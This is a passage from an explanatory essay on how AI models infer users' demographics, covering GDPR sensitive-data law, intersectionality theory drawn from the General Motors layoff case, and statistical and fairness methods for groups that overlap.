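| Who would use it, and for what | Average comfort (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

Participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could see accurate but private ones, and let some expire when a task was over. A single off switch for personalization does none of these things. Monteiro and colleagues propose showing each new inference alongside the messages that produced it, so the user can accept or reject it before the system relies on it. That would satisfy the invitation rule, but someone who uses an assistant every day might soon stop reading the requests.

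The study gives limited support to the inference rule. The participants knew a lot about AI, were mostly young, and had agreed to let a research tool analyze their chats. They also judged descriptions of themselves, not advice that had changed because of those descriptions. Someone might not mind an assistant guessing her race but still object if it recommended different neighborhoods as a result.

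### Inferred sensitive data in EU law

European law limits what companies and users can decide. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to data about matters such as race, religion, political views, health and sexual orientation. In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection can cover information that reveals such matters only indirectly.

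The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests. As Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains, the authorities published the declarations online, including information about a person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner". A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and according to the law firm Wiggin, the Court held that publishing it therefore counted as processing sensitive data. The test, as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, is whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". To process such data, a company needs a specific justification under Article 9, such as the person's explicit consent, as well as the legal basis the GDPR requires for all personal data.

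If Denise lived in the EU, her messages about choir practice could arguably meet this test, because they suggest her religion. Storing "probably Christian" in her profile would be even harder to defend. A dashboard that displayed an estimate of her race to give her control over it would also have to process sensitive data. But the case was about published declarations, and the court didn't decide whether a pattern in a model's activations counts as sensitive data if the company never reads it.

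Article 9 also leaves out some of the characteristics that matter most in the experiments. It doesn't list age, sex or income, and European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* notes that it doesn't explicitly list gender identity either. The GDPR's general rules still apply to such data, but Article 9's extra protection may not.

A 2025 draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, would have limited the rule's extra protection to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025). This would have excluded much of what a model can infer from ordinary conversations. The Commission dropped the change from its final proposal that November, as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

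The proposal still contains a new exception for processing sensitive data when developing and operating AI systems. During member states' negotiations, the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, where a company doesn't initially intend to process sensitive data. The narrower exception might cover a chatbot whose logs happen to mention users' religions, but probably not one designed to infer religion to personalize its answers. The Council agreed its position on October 21, 2026, with added safeguards for the exception. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (November 24, 2026), negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has adopted its own position, so the exception is not yet law.

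## What does this mean for people who belong to several groups at once?

A later version of the TalkTuner dashboard shows a user's gender and racial background separately, with no slider for being a Black woman. This matters only if being a Black woman has effects that race and gender don't have separately. Theories of intersectionality largely address this question, and the early evidence came from court cases rather than surveys.

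### The layoffs at General Motors

Crenshaw's best-known example is the suit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The figures here come from the Eighth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970, the company kept women off the assembly line at its St. Louis plant. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none were Black. The plant's only Black female employee before 1970 was a janitor. The plant then hired 6 Black women for production in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it laid off workers hired after May 24, 1968. About a quarter of its 8,561 employees lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor.

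The layoff rule looked only at hiring dates, so the explanation lies in who could get a production job before 1968. The ban on women didn't affect Black men, who could work on the line as White men did. White women could work in the cushion room. Black women had neither route. Suppose we write 1 for having a route and 0 for having none. Black men score the same as White men, and so do White women. Adding the effect of race (zero) to the effect of sex (zero) therefore predicts a 1 for Black women, but their actual score was 0. (This is a simplification. Other workers won part of a claim of broad racial discrimination at the same plant, so Black men's route was probably narrower than White men's.)

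A judge who asks only whether the plant hired women will find that it did, because women worked in the cushion room. The Eighth Circuit didn't entirely accept the trial court's reasoning, but it upheld part of the ruling on other grounds after two new Supreme Court decisions.

In Crenshaw's other two cases, the courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman tried to represent all the women at her company in a suit about promotions. The court refused because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman rather than simply as a woman. It limited her to statistics about qualified Black women, who were so few that promoting two would have met the expected number. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women proved extensive racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the court gave back pay only to Black women because it thought their interests conflicted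 with those of Black men.

So one court ignored the difference between Black women and White women, while another treated it as a reason a Black woman couldn't represent women. Crenshaw admits that objecting to both looks inconsistent. She replies that Black women's experiences sometimes match White women's, sometimes match Black men's, sometimes combine both kinds of discrimination and sometimes are specific to Black women. No single category will be right for every question Denise asks an assistant. If she asks whether her hospital underpays her, the useful comparison might be with men, with White colleagues or with everyone who isn't a Black woman.

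### What the theory claims

Later writers have used the idea to make several different claims. The philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva list several things the intersectional thesis could be about, including the nature of social categories, experience, oppression, the limits of discrimination law, and statistical modeling. Evidence against one of these claims may be irrelevant to another.

In *Intersectionality*, Collins and Bilge (2020) describe the concept as an investigation of how "intersecting power relations" influence societies and individual experience. In their account, race, class and gender shape one another. The theory is mainly about who has power over whom, which an immigration poll measures only indirectly.

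*Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) argues that Black women in universities were insiders by profession but remained marginal, and that many Black female intellectuals used this position to develop a distinctive standpoint on self, family and society. A standpoint is a way of understanding society that people develop from their position in it. One of Collins's themes is self-definition, in which Black women describe themselves instead of accepting other people's descriptions. The misportrayal experiments tested something similar by comparing personas with insiders' and outsiders' accounts.

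Intersectional invisibility is a related explanation from social psychology for why others overlook people like Denise. If people picture a typical Black person as a man and a typical woman as White, a Black woman is "non-prototypical" of both groups, so others may forget her or leave her out when they think about either one.

This effect seems to depend on what the observer believes. In *Intersectional invisibility*, Sternberg, Badea and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 397 participants had to remember statements by different speakers. Participants made more memory errors about North African gay men's statements if they personally thought being gay and being North African were highly incongruent. Someone who finds "Black Republican" a contradiction might likewise forget what Denise said. But human memory errors are poor evidence about language models, whose simulations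 of unusual combinations did no worse on survey questions than simulations of common ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use categories at all. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, distinguishes three approaches:

- **Anticategorical** research rejects fixed categories as fictions that simplify social life and help to produce inequality. It might ask why a form makes Denise pick a race in the first place.
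- **Intracategorical** research is critical of categories but uses them to study people at neglected intersections. It might interview Black Republican women about their churches and their party.
- **Intercategorical** research provisionally adopts existing categories to measure inequality between groups. It might compare Black women's pay with that of Black men, White women and White men.

McCall's own research takes the intercategorical approach, which she thought few people knew or used at the time. She argues that the methods produce different kinds of knowledge and that the field needs more than one method.

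### Do additive opinions count against the theory?

In the Pew data, the opinions of people with two identities were close to what adding the separate shift for each identity would predict. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also calculated how much weight each identity carries in a combination. Both weights would be 1 if opinions added up perfectly, and the medians were both 0.95. The squared distance between a pair's opinions and the population's was 0.0008 smaller than addition predicts, compared with an average of 0.0147, so on average the combinations were no more distinctive than addition predicts.

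This is evidence against the claim that every combination of identities must produce opinions that its parts can't predict, but it is weaker evidence about any particular combination. The −0.0008 is an average, so higher distinctiveness on some questions could cancel out lower distinctiveness on others. The calculation also left out pairs with fewer than 100 respondents, such as the roughly 30 Black Republicans in a single wave.

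The result is much weaker evidence about how people are treated. The Black women at General Motors might have had exactly the views on unions or taxes predicted by adding the effects of race and gender, and still have lost their jobs. The result also doesn't reveal much about experience, since a Black woman and a White man can both tell a pollster that they worry "a little" about their bills, for entirely different reasons. Rennard and Xypolopoulos likewise write that their test "neither captures nor contradicts" the account of intersectionality as structure and experience.

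Evidence of additive treatment wouldn't refute Crenshaw either. She includes the combined effect of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex among the forms of discrimination she lists. If race and sex discrimination each cost a worker $5,000 a year, a Black woman loses $10,000 without any interaction between the two, and intersectionality still seems relevant to her loss.

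Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. Suppose a company rejects 10 percent of White men, 20 percent of Black men and 20 percent of White women. Adding the differences predicts that it will reject 30 percent of Black women, while multiplying the ratios predicts 40 percent. If the real figure is 40 percent, a researcher who works with percentages will find an interaction and one who works with logarithms of the rates will find none, even though Black women face the same rejection rate in both analyses.

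A method called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy) can test additivity on outcomes such as illness or income as well as opinions. Researchers sort people into strata, such as low-income Black women over 65, and fit a model in which each person's outcome is the stratum's average plus an individual difference. The first result is the share of variation that lies between strata:

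$$\text{VPC}=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between strata and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance among people in the same stratum. They then add separate effects for age, race, sex and income and see how much of $\sigma_u^2$ is left. Whatever remains is the part that the separate effects can't explain by addition.

For example, if $\sigma_u^2=5$ and $\sigma_e^2=95$, strata account for 5 percent of the variation. If adding the separate effects to the model reduces $\sigma_u^2$ to 0.5, 90 percent of the variation between strata is additive, and interactions account for 0.5 percent of the total variation. According to Rennard and Xypolopoulos, MAIHDA studies generally find that additive effects account for most of the differences between strata, as in the Pew data. They add that interactions could still matter for predicting individuals.

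The 5 percent may be the more important number for an assistant, because even a perfect table of stratum averages, with every interaction included, would leave 95 percent of the differences between people unexplained.

### More combinations than respondents

If combinations matter, the obvious plan is to collect data on each one. The seven attributes in the Pew study (age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education) have few possible values, but they multiply quickly:

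$$4\times2\times6\times5\times3\times5\times6=21{,}600.$$

The waves had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Even if no two people in the largest wave had the same combination, more than half of the combinations would be empty. Finding 20 people for each would take at least 432,000 respondents, and far more in practice because some combinations are rare. The combinations also leave out Denise's job, her state and the fact that she looks after her mother. Adding one more yes-or-no attribute would double the number of combinations to 43,200.

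Additivity makes the problem much easier because a purely additive model needs only 25 numbers for each answer option: one baseline and, for each attribute, one shift for every value after the first. Allowing every pair of attributes to interact adds 240 more. With a survey of several thousand people, researchers can estimate the first 25 numbers well but all 265 only roughly.

Partial pooling lets the model depart from addition where a group has enough data. It starts with the additive prediction $a$ and moves toward the group's own average $\bar{x}$:

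$$\text{estimate}=a+w(\bar{x}-a).$$

The weight $w$ is the same as in the earlier shrinkage formula, except that $\tau^2$ is now the variance of groups' true departures from the additive prediction. In the earlier example, addition predicted that 60 percent of Black Republicans would support a policy. Suppose that 21 of 30 respondents, or 70 percent, support it. If true departures are typically about 3 percentage points, $w$ is 0.10 and the estimate is 61 percent. With 1,000 respondents and the same 70 percent support, $w$ would be 0.78 and the estimate 68 percent.

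This is sensible, because 21 out of 30 could easily be luck. But if Black Republicans really are an exception, the estimate won't show it until someone interviews many more of them. Partial pooling assumes that small groups are about as unusual as other groups, which keeps them from looking unusual by chance. That assumption is least accurate for the groups Crenshaw's theory is most concerned with, those whose combination of identities changes the outcome.

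### What overlapping fairness can guarantee

Fairness audits can also miss combinations. The invented figures below show how often an assistant gives useful career advice to four equally large groups.

| | Women (%) | Men (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| White | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| All | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Audits by race and by sex can both find no gap even when an assistant fails half of the Black women and half of the White men, but fails other users less often. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering, after a 2018 paper by Kearns and colleagues.

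One response is to make a system meet a requirement for many overlapping groups at once. Multicalibration, for example, requires predictions to be right on average within every group on a list. If a system predicts a 70 percent chance that each of 1,000 Black women will like a recommendation, about 700 of them should like it. The same must hold for its predictions about women, Black people and any other group on the list.

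These methods can catch the failure in the table if someone puts Black women on the list or includes a rule that generates such combinations. They don't solve the problem of sparse data, and in their usual forms their guarantees are weaker for smaller groups. They also allow flattening. If 70 percent of Black women like the recommendation, a system that predicts 70 percent for each of them is perfectly calibrated for Black women, even though it doesn't distinguish Denise from the other 999.

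In *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, Ling and Ziani (2026) compare several ways for systems that learn as they go to use overlapping groups. In their model, users arrive one after another, and the system recommends a few items to each and sees ratings only for those items. They measure how far its ratings fall short of those it would have gotten by recommending the best fixed list for each group.

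They first prove that ignoring groups can permanently worsen recommendations. Suppose two thirds of users like only item A, the rest like only item B, and the system can recommend one item. If it has no information about the current user, its best policy is to recommend A every time, so everyone in the minority gets an item they don't like. Collecting more ratings won't help, because they would only confirm that most people like A.

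A system with Denise's history could learn to recommend B without knowing her race or sex, so this result doesn't prove that assistants need demographics. The group-blind system in the model has no information about the current user, not even whether the same person rejected item A yesterday.

Ling and Ziani then tested three ways to use group information. The first learns separately about every exact combination of groups. It guarantees that the average shortfall for each combination eventually disappears, but a combination that is a hundred times rarer may need about a hundred times as many total visits for the same guarantee. The other two pool ratings from everyone in a group. One takes its whole list from whichever of the user's groups looks most promising, while the other can pick items from several of them. With eight groups and 15 items, pooling requires 135 averages, while separate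 learning requires up to 3,840.

In a simulation based on eight Goodreads book clubs, pooling worked better than separate learning when the system recommended one book at a time, for both common and rare combinations of groups. When it recommended five books, the pooling method that mixed items from several groups was still the best, but the method that took its list from a single group eventually did worse than separate learning. In a simulation based on nine themes from BoardGameGeek, a site for rating board games, separate learning often did better than both pooling methods.

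The difference mostly reflects how the researchers built the simulations. In the Goodreads simulation, they set the tastes of someone in two clubs to the average of the clubs' tastes, so pooling was bound to help. In the board game simulation, each combination kept the average ratings that its real members had given, and the researchers removed games that nearly everyone liked. This simulation may exaggerate how distinctive the combinations are, because it treats the noise in a small group's average ratings as the group's true taste.

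The experiments also used book clubs and game themes, not races or religions. They show that the better method depends on whether combinations inherit the tastes of their groups, but a developer can't learn from them whether Black women's preferences for career advice follow that pattern. Ling and Ziani suggest that future systems pool at first and switch to the exact combination once they have enough data. That would help with common combinations, but there may never be enough data on Denise's.

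### Does personalization make the choice of standpoint unnecessary?

Perhaps assistants should stop estimating groups. If an assistant learns what Denise wants from Denise herself, nobody has to decide whether to treat her as a woman, a Black woman or a Black Republican woman, and it no longer matters that most of the 21,600 combinations are empty. The annotation studies support this approach because people's own past judgments were a much better guide than their demographics. An individual record also fits Crenshaw's point that Black women's experiences sometimes match those of one larger group and sometimes another, because the record can show a different pattern on every question.

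The opposing view is that other people's outlooks still fill the gaps in the record. Part of this problem fades with time, since the prior counts for less as Denise provides more evidence. The choice of features can have a more lasting effect. For a reward model that treats each user as a mixture of shared preference types, we can write Denise's true preferences $\theta$ as

$$\theta=Bv+r,$$

where the columns of $B$ are the shared types, $v$ is her mixture of them and $r$ is whatever the types leave out. More ratings improve the estimate of $v$, but the system can't learn $r$ from any number of them. If its types cover only how blunt and how detailed people like advice to be, two hundred ratings will never teach it that Denise cares most about having Sundays free.

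Developers usually learn the types from many users' ratings, so common concerns are more likely to get a type of their own. The experiments with simulated users are consistent with this, since two personalized models kept applying the majority's preferences to users with rare tastes. This argument is weaker for chatbots than for reward models, because an assistant that reads Denise's old messages has no fixed list of types and could notice the remark about Sundays. But a chatbot still has to judge which of her remarks matter, and it learned what usually matters from other people.

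Defaults are harder to notice than explicit categories. Crenshaw points out in a footnote that White men who sue for "reverse discrimination" also base their claims on race and sex together. They can't show that the employer discriminated against all White people or all men, since it treated White women and Black men well. Yet she found no court that had rejected such a claim for combining the two. She concludes that courts saw White men as the norm and Black women as a special class. This resembles the neighborhood recommendations that hardly changed when a user said he was White. A system may have no category for the people its defaults suit best, because the defaults already work for them.

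It doesn't follow that Denise's assistant should start from a Black feminist standpoint instead. Collins describes ideas that many Black female intellectuals developed, and Denise, a Republican, may reject many of them. Assuming she shares them because she is a Black woman would be stereotyping, even though the ideas came from Black women. It would be better to ask her what she wants and give her a default she can see and change. Someone still has to choose that default, so personalization makes the choice of standpoint matter less but doesn't eliminate it.

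The other objection concerns shared disadvantage, and more data about Denise doesn't answer it. General Motors hired Emma DeGraffenreid on June 12, 1973, and laid her off on January 15, 1974. If she had asked an assistant why, it could have answered, correctly, that the company laid off people with her hiring date. Each of the other women would have gotten the same kind of answer. The pattern appears only when somebody counts the Black women affected, which an assistant can't do from one user's data, however complete. Collins (1990), in *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination*, insists on changes in political and economic institutions as well as in individuals' consciousness, and advice tailored to one person is better suited to changing consciousness.

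Suppose Denise asks why she keeps missing out on promotions. Tips for her next interview may be useful, but they treat the problem as hers alone. Telling her that the hospital discriminates would be over-inference. A good adviser could suggest that she find out how often the hospital promotes women, Black employees and Black women. She would want all three figures because, as *Moore* shows, the figure for Black women, which describes her most precisely, may be based on too few people to prove anything.

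Much of this dispute goes away if we separate prediction from auditing, a distinction McCall's approaches help to draw. An assistant can predict what Denise likes without using categories, while an auditor uses them provisionally to check whom the assistant serves badly. The auditor needs some users to disclose their demographics, but the assistant doesn't need to see them. The two sides still disagree about how well personalization works for people with unusual combinations of identities, which experiments could test.

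| Claim | Closest evidence | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| A user's own record makes group information unnecessary | Past judgments beat demographics on average | Compare Black women with Black men, White women and White men as their records grow |
| Other people's preferences fill the gaps | Some models failed simulated users with rare tastes | Give the same real users systems with different priors and see how long the advice differs |
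| Features leave out what matters to some users | Follows from how some reward models work | Ask users from each combination which of their concerns the system never picked up |
| Individual advice hides shared disadvantage | The General Motors layoffs | Give workers advice with and without group statistics and see who notices a pattern |

The first test is feasible for race and sex. Suppose personalization narrows the accuracy gap between Black and White users by 5 points less among women than among men. If the improvement in accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, a study needs about 125 people in each of the four groups, or 500 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A collection such as PRISM, with 1,396 people, is large enough overall, though it may not include enough Black women.

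Denise's combination is harder to test. Adding party makes eight groups, and detecting a three-way effect of the same size takes about 250 people in each. That requires about 500 Black Republicans, half of them women, which is more than sixteen times the number in one wave of Pew's panel.
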